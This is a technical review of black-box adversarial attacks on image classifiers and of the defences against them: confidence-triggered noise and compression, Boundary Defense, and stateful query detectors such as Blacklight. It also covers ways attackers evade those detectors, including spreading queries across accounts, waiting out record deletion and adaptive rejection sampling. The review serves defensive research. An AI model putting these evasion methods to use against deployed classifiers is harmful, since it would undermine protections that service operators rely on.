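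An operator who wants to keep 94% clean accuracy can use always-on noise of 0.02 instead of a trigger. The triggered noise of 0.05 in the table beats this weaker always-on noise by only six points.

### Stronger evidence on CIFAR-100

The results for random cropping on CIFAR-100 are harder to attribute to chance. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 60% and robust accuracy 17%. Cropping the 32-pixel-wide images to 27 pixels whenever confidence was below 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 37% and lowered clean accuracy to 58%. Neighbouring settings gave similar results. A 26-pixel crop gave the same two figures, and a threshold of 0.7 with the 27-pixel crop gave 40% robust and 57% clean accuracy. Always-on noise of 0.02 also gave 58% clean accuracy, but only 26% robust accuracy.

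Noise of 0.05 shows a similar pattern on this dataset. Applied to every query, it raised robust accuracy from 15% to 46% but cut clean accuracy from 60% to 46%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, robust accuracy was 38% and clean accuracy was 53%, which kept about three quarters of the gain in robust accuracy and halved the loss in clean accuracy.

The CIFAR-100 classifier is often unsure, so the trigger has more chances to fire. Even so, robust accuracy is 37%, meaning the attacker succeeded on 63 of the 100 pictures.

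Cropping was much less useful on CIFAR-10. With crops of 25 to 29 pixels, always-on cropping gave a robust accuracy of 33% to 39%, compared with 41% with no defence. Cropping only when triggered can restore the clean accuracy lost to always-on cropping, but removing the cropping entirely also restores it.

### An attack that fails anyway

The ImageNet results for noise and cropping are of little use for judging protection, because PopSkipJump failed on 97% of the pictures even without a defence. Noise could hardly improve on that, and strong always-on noise (0.1) lowered robust accuracy to 79% and clean accuracy to 68%. Zimmer and colleagues explain that noise flips labels more easily when there are many classes and many pixels, and in an untargeted attack any flip away from the correct label helps the attacker. A threshold of 0.3 limited the damage, mostly by keeping the noise switched off,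 and gave 94% robust and 80% clean accuracy.

### JPEG compression against SurFree

The largest gains came from JPEG compression, which is deterministic. On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier had a robust accuracy of 21% against SurFree. Compressing inputs at a quality setting of 50 when the classifier's confidence was below 0.5 raised this to 55%, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy.

That 34-point gain is one of the paper's headline results, but it is unstable across thresholds. With the same compression, robust accuracy was 30% at a threshold of 0.4, 46% at 0.6 and 32% at 0.7. On CIFAR-100, with a quality setting of 85, thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave 79%, 47%, 90%, 51% and 94%. Differences of more than 40 points are far too large to be sampling error. Something else must have varied between runs, perhaps the image the attack started from.

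The ImageNet results are more consistent. At a threshold of 0.3, all seven quality settings gave a robust accuracy between 76% and 82%, up from 61% with no defence, and clean accuracy stayed at 79% or 80%. At a quality setting of 75, triggered compression beat always-on compression, with a robust accuracy of 82% compared with 72% and a clean accuracy of 80% compared with 76%. The trigger may help because it makes the boundary irregular, while SurFree relies on a regular one. The attacker sees the labels of compressed pictures inside the low-confidence strip and the labels of the originals outside it. An attack designed for irregular boundaries might do much better.

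### Compared with retraining the classifier

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It takes a lot of computation, and an operator cannot simply add it to a finished classifier, but it protected much better against PopSkipJump than triggered cropping did. At a clean accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 83%, compared with 43% for triggered cropping. At a clean accuracy of 88%, a version of adversarial training that lets the operator adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy after training reached a robust accuracy of 77%, compared with 46% for triggered cropping.

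The comparison is a little unfair to the trigger because Zimmer and colleagues used their cropping results. Triggered noise of 0.05 with a threshold of 0.97 had 87% clean and 64% robust accuracy, which would have reduced the second gap from 31 points to about 13. Against SurFree, at 91% clean accuracy, triggered compression had 84% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained model had 76%. At 88% clean accuracy, however, triggered compression had 75% and the adjustable model had 82%. The trigger's main advantage is therefore that it is easy to add to an existing classifier.

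Zimmer and colleagues did not test any score-based attacks, although these attacks can make progress while confidence is still above the threshold. The evidence on them comes from the other defence that uses this trigger.

### Boundary Defense

Boundary Defense, by Aithal and Li, returns the classifier's probabilities unchanged if the highest one is above a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise it adds separate Gaussian noise to each probability, usually with a standard deviation of 0.1, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. A decision-based attacker gets the label of the class with the highest probability after the noise is added.

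This noise is more disruptive on ImageNet than its size suggests, because there are 1,000 classes. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.32 here. If the leading class has a probability of 0.25, an unrelated class with almost no probability will usually overtake it, so the label is close to random when the leading probability is below a threshold of 0.3.

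Aithal and Li give a mathematical argument that this costs ordinary users very little. Let $s$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and let $N$ be the number of classes. They treat the other $N-1$ probabilities as independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and $(1-s)/(N-1)$. They then set aside the strongest rival and call the sum of the rest $Y$. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the rival has $1-s-Y$, and the classifier is right when

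$$s > 1-s-Y, \quad\text{that is,}\quad Y > 1-2s.$$

With 1,000 classes, $Y$ is always close to $(1-s)/2$, so the condition becomes $s > 1/3$. The paper concludes that when $s$ is below 0.32, the classifier is almost never right and a service can safely scramble its answers.

The assumptions contradict each other. If no rival can exceed $(1-s)/(N-1)$, then a correct class with a probability of 0.3 has no rival above 0.0007 and is always predicted. The derivation reaches one third only because it later gives the strongest rival all the leftover probability, which is about half of $1-s$. The conclusion also fails for a well-calibrated classifier, which by definition is right about a quarter of the time when its confidence is 25%.

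The practical claim is better supported than the derivation. Aithal and Li measured a loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points at a threshold of 0.3, depending on the network, and nearly 5 points at thresholds above 0.6.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The paper's best-known result is that Boundary Defense, at a threshold of 0.3, reduces the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet to almost zero. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular wrong label. The supplement shows that the defense is much less effective against untargeted attacks, which are easier for the attacker. The table shows attack success rates on 100 ImageNet pictures. SimBA, like the Square attack, is a score-based attack that searches by trial and error.

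| Attack | No defence | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, targeted | 100% | 69% | 8% | – |
| SimBA, targeted | 96.5% | 6% | 2% | – |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 100% | 34% | 0% | – |
| Square, untargeted | 100% | – | 38% | 30% |
| SimBA, untargeted | 100% | – | 96% | 0% |

The strip formula suggests why. An untargeted attacker only has to raise the most likely wrong class above the correct one. If those two classes hold most of the probability, each has a little under one half when they tie, so confidence stays above a threshold of 0.3 and the defence is not triggered. A targeted attacker has to raise a class that may be quite unlike the picture. According to Aithal and Li, the original class loses its probability before the target has gained much, so at some stage every class has a low probability.

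Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, fit this explanation well. The untargeted Square attack succeeded on 92% of pictures with no defence, 89% with a threshold of 0.5 and 10% with a threshold of 0.7. On ImageNet, the success rate of untargeted SimBA fell from 96% at a threshold of 0.3 to zero at 0.4, which also suggests that the attack crossed the boundary at confidences within that range. It is surprising, though, that almost every picture did so.

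For ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 is a poor choice against untargeted attacks. Aithal and Li report that a threshold of 0.6 reduced the Square attack's success rate to 15% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. They compare this with other defences, including always-on input noise, under which the attack succeeded 51.9% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. But they took most of the figures for other defences from Qin and colleagues and chose their own distortion limits, so the comparison doesn't establish which defence is better.

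### What counted as success

The zeros for targeted decision-based attacks also need careful reading, because these tests had no distortion limit. An attacker could have scored 100% by submitting the starting picture, which already had the target label.

A success rate of zero under such a rule means that the attack software moved to the boundary, where labels are unreliable, and ended with a picture that no longer had the target label. The defence clearly disrupted the software. Whether it would stop an attacker who stays a small distance from the boundary is a separate question about attacks designed around the defence.

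The missing limit also distorts the comparison between Boundary Defense and adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump succeeded 100% of the time against every adversarially trained classifier for which Aithal and Li report a result, but only 7% of the time against Boundary Defense with a threshold of 0.7. However, adversarial training works by forcing the attacker to make larger changes, and a test without a distortion limit does not measure this effect. Zimmer and colleagues set a limit, and in their tests adversarially trained models did far better than the trigger against PopSkipJump, a close relative of HopSkipJump.

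Aithal and Li also raised the query budget from 10,000 to ten billion and found no clear increase in attack success. It is unlikely that any attack used the full budget, because ten billion queries at a thousand per second would take almost four months for a single picture. The attacks probably stopped for other reasons, in which case the test provides little evidence about attackers willing to make many more queries.

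### The re-tests of 2026

Boundary Defense performs badly in two 2026 papers that compare it with other methods. Dashtbani and colleagues used the same limits as in their tests of input noise, including 10,000 queries per picture. Javeri and colleagues allowed the same pixel changes but only 1,000 queries. All the attacks were untargeted, and the table gives their success rates.

| Attack and test | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
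|---|---|---|
| Square, Dashtbani and colleagues | 66% | 88% |
| Square, Javeri and colleagues | 64% | 84% |
| SignHunter, Dashtbani and colleagues | 43% | 76% |
| SignHunter, Javeri and colleagues | 39% | 69% |
| Bandit, Dashtbani and colleagues | 51% | 82% |
| Bandit, Javeri and colleagues | 48% | 76% |

The re-tests appear to have left out the trigger, so their 88% success rate may not refute the claim of "almost zero". Dashtbani and colleagues describe the defence as adding random noise to the logits and list only one setting, a noise level of 1. Javeri and colleagues also describe noise of 1 on the logits. Neither paper gives a confidence threshold.

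The trigger almost certainly did not work in Dashtbani and colleagues' version of Boundary Defense. They measured how far each defence moved the class probabilities of CIFAR-10 pictures. A working trigger would have left the probabilities unchanged for every picture above the confidence threshold, so the smallest movement would have been zero. They report a minimum of 0.0000075 for Boundary Defense, which is tiny but means that the noise reached even the pictures about which the classifier was most certain.

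The noise was also different. Aithal and Li refer to "softmax logits", but their formula adds noise to the probabilities computed from the logits. Noise of 1 on the logits hardly affects a very confident prediction but has a large effect near a tie. When two classes are tied, this logit noise disturbs the gap between their probabilities nearly four times as much as noise of 0.1 on the probabilities.

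A third difference is the distortion limit. Aithal and Li used Euclidean distance throughout, and the Square attack is weaker under that kind of limit. With a Euclidean limit of 5 on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 39% of pictures in the test by Dashtbani and colleagues and 60% in the test by Javeri and colleagues. The 39% is close to the 38% that Aithal and Li found for their triggered version, but the noise and the limits differed. The two re-tests are not fully independent, since they come from the same university department and share an author.

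The re-tests are therefore evidence about always-on noise in the logits, and how well Boundary Defense performs with its threshold is still uncertain. They are a bad sign, though, because adding a trigger to the same noise would give score-based attackers exact answers above the threshold, which should make their search easier. If noise that strong near the boundary stops the Square attack on only about an eighth of ImageNet pictures, the near-zero figures for targeted attacks are a poor guide to what an untargeted attacker could do.

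Follow-up work on the confidence trigger is scarce. Zimmer and colleagues published their method at the AAAI conference in March 2024. Two of them, Zimmer and Karame, have since turned to a different approach in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, which studies how training settings such as the learning rate and batch size affect a classifier's resistance to query-based and transfer attacks. An obvious missing experiment is an untargeted, score-based attack on a classifier that adds noise to its inputs only when its confidence is low, with enough pictures to measure a difference of five points.

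## Similarity to earlier queries as the trigger

A confidence trigger misses the queries that a score-based attacker sends while the classifier is still sure of its answer. A similarity trigger can catch them because it compares each query with a record of earlier ones and flags those that are too similar. Researchers call this stateful detection. Almost all published systems refuse the flagged query or ban the account that sent it, so their results show how well similarity works as a trigger, but not how well it would work to give random answers to flagged queries.

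### Why probing produces near-duplicates

Attackers learn from small differences between answers, so they send many small variations on one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes how this works in the label-only version of the NES attack, where the attacker can't see scores and has to estimate them. At each of four points near the current picture, the attacker sends 50 variations, none of which changes any pixel value by more than 0.001, and counts how often each label comes back, so one gradient estimate takes 200 queries. On CIFAR-10, the variations lie at an average Euclidean distance of 0.032 from the point they surround. Only about one in a thousand ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures has an average distance below 5.07 to its 50 nearest neighbours.

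The distortion limit also keeps attack queries close together, since any two pictures within $\varepsilon$ of the original are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of pictures.

### A learned measure of similarity

Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of resemblance. Raising every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05 moves it a distance of $0.05\sqrt{3072} \approx 2.77$, although it still looks almost the same. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, called an encoder, to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers that stays similar when someone rotates, shifts or brightens the picture. The training penalty is

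$$\|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\right).$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a picture and an altered copy of it, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two different pictures. The first term pulls $e_i$ and $e_p$ together, and the second pushes $e_j$ and $e_n$ apart until their squared distance reaches $m^2$, which the researchers set to 10.

The detector then works as follows:

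1. It encodes the new query and finds its 50 nearest neighbours among the same user's earlier queries.
2. It averages the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query. The operator bans the account and clears its record.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if a user sent them all in random order. Because the detector requires 50 neighbours, a few accidental duplicates do not raise an alarm, but the first alarm cannot come before the 51st query.

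The detector's alarms measured how many accounts an attacker would lose, but did not stop the attacks. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while the label-only NES attack needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) applied the same detector to attackers who repurpose a classifier for a different task. They point out that a detector that clears its record after each alarm can raise at most one alarm per $k+1$ queries, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. With $k=50$, the maximum for the Boundary Attack is 14,720/51, or about 289, so the detector raised an alarm almost every time it could.

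Li and colleagues report that this detector flags under 2% of attack queries and that attackers who keep opening new accounts succeed 78% to 100% of the time. The flag rate is low because the detector clears its record after each alarm, which limits it to one alarm per 51 queries, or about 2%. The rate therefore does not show that the encoder fails to recognise attacks. An operator who wanted to randomise the answers would have to keep the record after an alarm, because a trigger has to fire on most of the attacker's queries.

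*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the small encoder with an adapted CLIP, a large pre-trained image model. Its detector needs only one close match, and it caught seven types of attack within five queries more than 99% of the time.

### Blacklight's hashes

Comparing pictures one by one is slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare a single ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones. Blacklight replaces each picture with a short fingerprint:

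1. Round the pixel values into bins 50 brightness steps wide, which removes most tiny changes.
2. Write the picture as one long row of values and slide a window along it, 20 values wide for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
3. Apply a one-way hash function, mixed with a secret random value, to each window. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 hashes.
4. Keep the 50 numerically largest hashes as the fingerprint.
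5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

Hash values are effectively random, so the 50 largest act as a random sample of the windows. The same picture always gives the same sample, but no one can predict which windows it will include without the secret value.

By a rough calculation, noise of 0.001 shifts a pixel value by about a fifth of a brightness step on average. If values lie evenly within the bins, about one in 250 crosses into another bin. A window of 50 values stays unchanged with probability $0.996^{50} \approx 0.82$, so about 40 of the 50 hashes match. With noise of 0.01, about one value in 25 changes bin, only about an eighth of the windows stay unchanged, and about six hashes match. The larger steps that help attackers against random noise therefore also make their queries harder to match.

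In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 98.4% of the queries in the NES attack, 96.4% in HopSkipJump and 68.8% in the Boundary Attack, with the first flags coming after 2, 6 and 28 queries respectively. The false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. When the operator refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

A fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million need 1.6 gigabytes. Searching 100,000 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grows with the size of the record because the system looks up each hash directly. With the encoder, search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries.

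### Looking at the whole sequence

Both detectors judge one query at a time, so an attacker can try to make each query just different enough from earlier ones to avoid detection. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead adds up the evidence over a sequence of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided their similarity exceeds a minimum derived from ordinary images. The anomaly score of the resulting graph is the sum of the similarities along its links.

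Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, and each one after the first shares 30% of its hashes with the closest earlier query. None would reach Blacklight's threshold of one half. But the 199 links, at 0.3 each, add up to a score of about 60, while most ordinary queries have no links.

A statistical test for outliers picks out graphs with unusually high scores. A small neural network then analyses the shape of any such graph with more than 15 queries. Probing tends to produce a cluster of variations around one point, then a step to the next point and another cluster. Ordinary pictures that look similar do not form this pattern. When the researchers removed the network, the average false-alarm rate rose from zero to 5.3% in a test with one attack. To save time, the system keeps the 20 highest-scoring graphs in memory and moves the rest to disk.

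When attackers sent 1% of the queries, the system flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of ordinary ones, averaged over six attacks and four image datasets. It needed about 20 queries to recognise an attack, while Blacklight needed about five but flagged only 71% of attack queries. The average search took 1.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query and 14.5 milliseconds per ImageNet query, three to eleven times faster than Blacklight on the same machine.

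The two papers report very different results for Blacklight against the Boundary Attack. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 95% of the attack's queries in its designers' test and 3% in the test by Li, Zhang and colleagues. The designers ran a targeted attack that typically took about 70,000 queries, while the later test used an untargeted version that took about 6,500. Long searches end with many tiny steps, which are easy to match, and this may explain the difference. Any coverage figure for Blacklight therefore depends heavily on the attack used to measure it.

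Li, Zhang and colleagues also used the frames of 100 face videos as queries, to represent ordinary users who send near-duplicates. Blacklight flagged 31.7% of the frames, and PIHA, another detector based on image hashes, flagged 23.7%. Query Provenance Analysis flagged 0.23%.

### Adding the time pattern of the scores

Security cameras create the same problem because consecutive frames share most of their background. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a two-phase detector that uses the classifier's scores to tell such footage from an attack.

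The first phase resembles Blacklight but uses wider bins, of 80 brightness steps, and rounds some values up at random. It groups similar queries into sequences. Once a sequence has 15 queries, the second phase lists the probability that the classifier gave, for each query, to the class it predicted for the first one. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. In footage of an unchanging scene, it should fluctuate without a pattern.

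The detector checks for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test, which computes

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sequence, $r_k$ is the correlation between probabilities $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ means that earlier probabilities help to predict later ones. The detector flags the sequence if a value that large would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

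Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and 2,000 camera stills. They used five attacks, including HopSkipJump and Square. The table gives the average share of attack queries and of ordinary queries that each detector flagged. The researchers tuned one version of Blacklight to maximise its accuracy on this kind of traffic.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, attack | ImageNet, ordinary |
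|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

The paper defines its false-positive rate in one place as the share of ordinary queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are ordinary. The second definition cannot be right, because the true-positive and false-positive rates would then add up to 100%, and they don't. So the detector probably flagged 6% of ordinary ImageNet queries, which is a lot for a service with many honest users, even if camera stills made this traffic unusually difficult.

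The researchers also shuffled the camera stills in this test, which removed any gradual change, such as a sunset or a passing lorry, that could resemble the drift the second phase looks for. A more convincing test used 100 sequences of successive stills. The two-phase detector flagged none of them, while default Blacklight flagged 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. The two-phase detector also flagged none of the 100 sequences made by adding random noise to one picture, which the researchers counted as harmless. However, an attacker who estimates gradients sends batches very similar to these, and the five attacks did not include NES.

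### What the detectors cost to run

The figures below come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The false-alarm rates exclude the face videos.

| Detector | False alarms | Queries before first flag | Storage | Search time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | 0.1% | 51 or more | 512 bytes per query | grows with the record |
| Blacklight | under 0.1% | 2 to 48 | 1,600 bytes per query | a few milliseconds |
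| Query Provenance Analysis | 0.04% | about 20 | fingerprint and at most one link per query | 2 to 15 milliseconds |
| Two-phase detector | 0% to 6% | 20 to 45 | about 25 megabytes in total | 2 to 5 milliseconds |

Storing earlier queries takes little space. Even a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the limit on Google's image service when Chen and colleagues wrote, would fill only 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours. The two-phase detector saves memory by storing its windows in a compact form that allows occasional false matches and by discarding old sequences.

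### The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms

An operator can catch more attacks by accepting weaker matches, but this also flags more ordinary queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to calculate the limits of this trade-off. They write $\alpha^{det}$ for the share of attack queries that a detector flags and $\alpha^{fp}$ for the share of ordinary queries that it flags.

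In their simplest model, a picture is a single number. Each ordinary picture lies near its own whole number. The detector rounds every query and flags it if an earlier query rounded to the same whole number. An ordinary picture that strays far enough to round to a neighbour's number counts as a false alarm. The attacker takes an ordinary picture and adds Gaussian noise of size $\beta$. The detection rate then obeys

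$$\alpha^{det} \le 1 - 2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right)(1-\alpha^{fp}).$$

A picture exactly on a whole number is the hardest to move to a different rounded value, but noise of more than 0.5 in either direction still moves it. Noise of size 0.5 does this 32% of the time, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most $1 - 0.317 \times 0.99 \approx 69\%$ of attack queries. The limit rises to 95% if the attacker halves the noise and falls to 39% if the attacker doubles it. Accepting 10% false alarms would raise the 69% only to 71%, so in this model the limit depends far more on the attacker's noise than on the false-alarm rate the operator accepts.

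For pictures with $d$ values, the paper uses the probability that every value rounds differently, although one changed value is enough to escape an exact match. The resulting inequality is still true, but its limit approaches 100% as $d$ grows. The probability that at least one value rounds differently gives a tighter limit. With ten values, noise of 0.25 and 1% false alarms, the tighter limit is about 63%, compared with almost 100% from the printed formula. Blacklight is much less fragile because it compares many short windows, and a changed value affects only the windows that contain it.

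A second theorem covers more general detectors, which compare features computed from the pictures. It assumes that the distance between two pictures' features always lies between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the pictures. If $M$ is the average distance between two ordinary pictures and $\delta$ is the attacker's noise, then

$$\alpha^{det} \le P\!\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right).$$

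Since $K_U \ge K_L$, the right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets is at least $M$. The theorem therefore limits detection only when the noise can be as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, and no practical attack uses that much noise.

Experiments by Hooda and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured false alarms for Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures and detection on 100 attacked ones. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant flagging more ordinary pictures, and larger noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the noise exceeded 0.01, which agrees with the rough calculation for Blacklight. But larger noise also made the attackers' gradient estimates less useful.

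### Spreading queries over accounts and time

Chen and colleagues keep a separate record for each user. An attacker could avoid setting off an alarm by sending only 50 queries from each account, but the Boundary Attack would then need about 294 accounts, roughly as many as it would otherwise lose to bans. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account.

Blacklight, Query Provenance Analysis and AdvQDet compare queries from all users, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries across several accounts. Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed four simultaneous attacks into ordinary traffic, and their system flagged 94% to 97% of the attack queries. However, a shared record allows one user's queries to set off the trigger for another. The standard test collections consist mostly of distinct pictures, so the low false-alarm rates measured on them may not hold for a service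 where thousands of people upload the same popular photograph.

Attackers can also wait for the defence to delete its record of queries. Blacklight does this periodically, for instance once a day, so an attacker can stop at each refusal and resume after the deletion. Li and colleagues found that the fastest attack would have to wait for 1,092 deletions, which would take about three years at one a day. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attack on their own system would take 333 days. They divide the average attack length of 6,721 queries by the 20 queries that an attacker can send each day before detection.

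Some attacks are much shorter than that average. SurFree needed only 167 queries per CIFAR-10 picture, and the system detected it after about 45, so a patient attacker might finish in four days. Attackers can also work on many pictures at once if the pictures do not resemble one another, and could then produce hundreds of adversarial examples in a year.

If the record holds a fixed number of queries, the attacker can push out old ones by sending filler queries. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example with a record of 10,000 queries, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended service.

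### Attacks designed to avoid similarity

An attacker can try to evade detection by transforming every query before sending it, for example by rotating or brightening the picture. Chen and colleagues tested many such transformations against their encoder. The most effective was a neural network trained to make copies that look different but keep their label. With this network, the NES attack succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms on average. The encoder still performed better than a detector that compared raw pixels, which raised only 12 alarms, but the attacker needed far fewer accounts than before.

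Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS) is more dangerous. It uses the detector's refusals to estimate how much the queries must differ, then adjusts the attack. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, attacks using OARS succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, but only 4% against their own system, Query Provenance Analysis. Its worst result was 20%, against the Square attack on CIFAR-10. Some of those Square attacks succeeded within ten queries, before the graph was large enough to examine.

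Lee and colleagues report that OARS never succeeded against the first phase of their detector within 50,000 queries. However, they tested only 20 images from each dataset, and their version of the attack may have been weak, since it also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Li, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two underlying attacks.

### Refusing or answering at random

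No published study appears to have measured random answers triggered by similarity to earlier queries, so the case for them rests on argument, the best of which comes from OARS. A refusal shows the attacker that the query was too similar to an earlier one, and enough refusals reveal the threshold, whereas a random answer looks like any other answer. An attacker who waits for the record to be deleted also relies on refusals to know when to stop.

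An attacker has more trouble telling whether a similarity trigger has fired than whether a confidence trigger has. With a confidence trigger, the attacker can send a query twice, and identical scores suggest that the trigger did not fire. This test reveals little about the first query under a similarity trigger, because the second copy is a near-duplicate and can set off the trigger itself.

A refusal gives the attacker no information about the classifier, whereas a noisy answer gives some. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against copying a classifier, points out that an attacker can recover the rest by repeating the query. Adding noise of 0.02 to every query still let the Square attack succeed on most CIFAR-10 pictures, and adding it only to flagged queries is unlikely to work better.

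The noise would have to be much stronger. This is acceptable if only 0.1% of ordinary queries trigger it, since even a loss of 30 percentage points on the triggering queries would lower overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. But very strong noise produces absurd labels, which an attacker would soon notice, so the operator has to give up some secrecy to get more protection.

Innocent users may prefer a refusal to an answer based on a randomised input. Suppose a service that labels video frames used Blacklight as its trigger, with the 31.7% false-alarm rate from the face videos. Refusing the flagged queries would leave almost a third of the frames unlabelled, but the user would know which ones. Randomising them instead, with the same 30-point loss in accuracy, would add wrong labels to nearly a tenth of all frames without warning.

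Li and colleagues considered having Blacklight return misleading answers but chose to have it refuse suspicious queries instead. They argued that convincing false answers take more computation and record-keeping, and that the operator might accidentally give an attacker a valid answer. Adding simple noise largely avoids the extra computation and record-keeping, but it can still give an attacker valid answers because many noisy answers are correct.

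As a compromise, AdvQDet can return the stored answer to an earlier query when a new query closely resembles it. The attacker learns nothing new, even by repeating the query, and an honest user with a near-duplicate picture will usually get a sensible label. If the service returns scores, however, identical scores for two different pictures would reveal the method.

The closest experiment to giving attackers a deceptive answer comes from malware detection. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several signals from the query history and answers "malware" whenever they indicate an attack, so the attacker may not realise that the defence has intervened. The system reduced the success of attacks on Android and Windows malware classifiers by more than 80%. "Malware" is a safe default when the attacker wants a file to pass as harmless, but a general image classifier has no equivalent label.

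## Unfamiliar or apparently manipulated inputs as the trigger

A trigger can also examine each picture on its own, without a record of earlier queries. It can measure how much the picture differs from the training data, or it can look for traces of deliberate alteration. People often confuse the two signals, but they disagree in important cases:

- A street photographed in fog may be unlike anything in a training set of sunny streets, yet nobody has tampered with it.
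- An adversarial example made from a sunny street photo looks like an ordinary training picture, and the classifier may mislabel it with 99% confidence.
- A messaging app that compresses a photo alters pixels throughout the picture, with no hostile purpose.

A trigger based on unfamiliarity will tend to fire on a photo of a foggy street and miss an adversarial example. A manipulation detector should catch the adversarial example and ignore the fog, but it may also fire on a compressed photo.

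### Measuring unfamiliarity

Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". The simplest way to detect them is with the same confidence threshold that Zimmer and colleagues use to find queries near the decision boundary. This works to the extent that the classifier assigns low confidence to its predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Extra training can strengthen that tendency. In outlier exposure, the operator collects pictures that belong to none of the classes and adds a second term to the training penalty:

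$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x'),U)\big]$$

The first term trains the network to label ordinary pictures from $D_{\text{in}}$ correctly. The second trains it to output the uniform distribution $U$ for an outlier from $D_{\text{out}}$, giving every class the same probability. With ten classes, each would ideally get 10%. The weight of the second term is $\lambda$. The operator has to retrain the classifier, so this trigger is harder to add to a finished model than a plain confidence threshold.

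### Misleading attackers who copy a classifier

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) presents the best-developed defence triggered by unfamiliar inputs. Adaptive Misinformation is designed to stop attackers from copying a model by training a clone on the classifier's answers. An attacker could use the clone as a competing product or as a surrogate model for a transfer attack.

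The attacker often has no pictures like those the classifier was built for and uses whatever is available. A dog-breed classifier, for example, still gives informative answers when sent pictures of cats. One attack, KnockoffNets, sends pictures from an unrelated collection. Another, Jacobian-based data augmentation, starts with a few genuine examples and repeatedly alters them. KnockoffNets queries need not resemble one another, so a record of past queries is little help against that attack. But Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a CIFAR-10 classifier had much lower confidence on both attacks' queries than on ordinary test pictures.

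Their defence handles a query as follows:

1. The classifier $f$, trained with outlier exposure, computes its class probabilities and its confidence $y_{\max}$.
2. A second network $\hat f$, trained to give wrong answers, computes its own probabilities.
3. The service returns a blend of the two, $(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha\hat f(x)$, with

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{1000\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

The factor of 1,000 makes the blend almost an on-off switch. The weight on the wrong answers rises from under 1% when confidence is 0.005 above the threshold $\tau$ to over 99% when it is 0.005 below.

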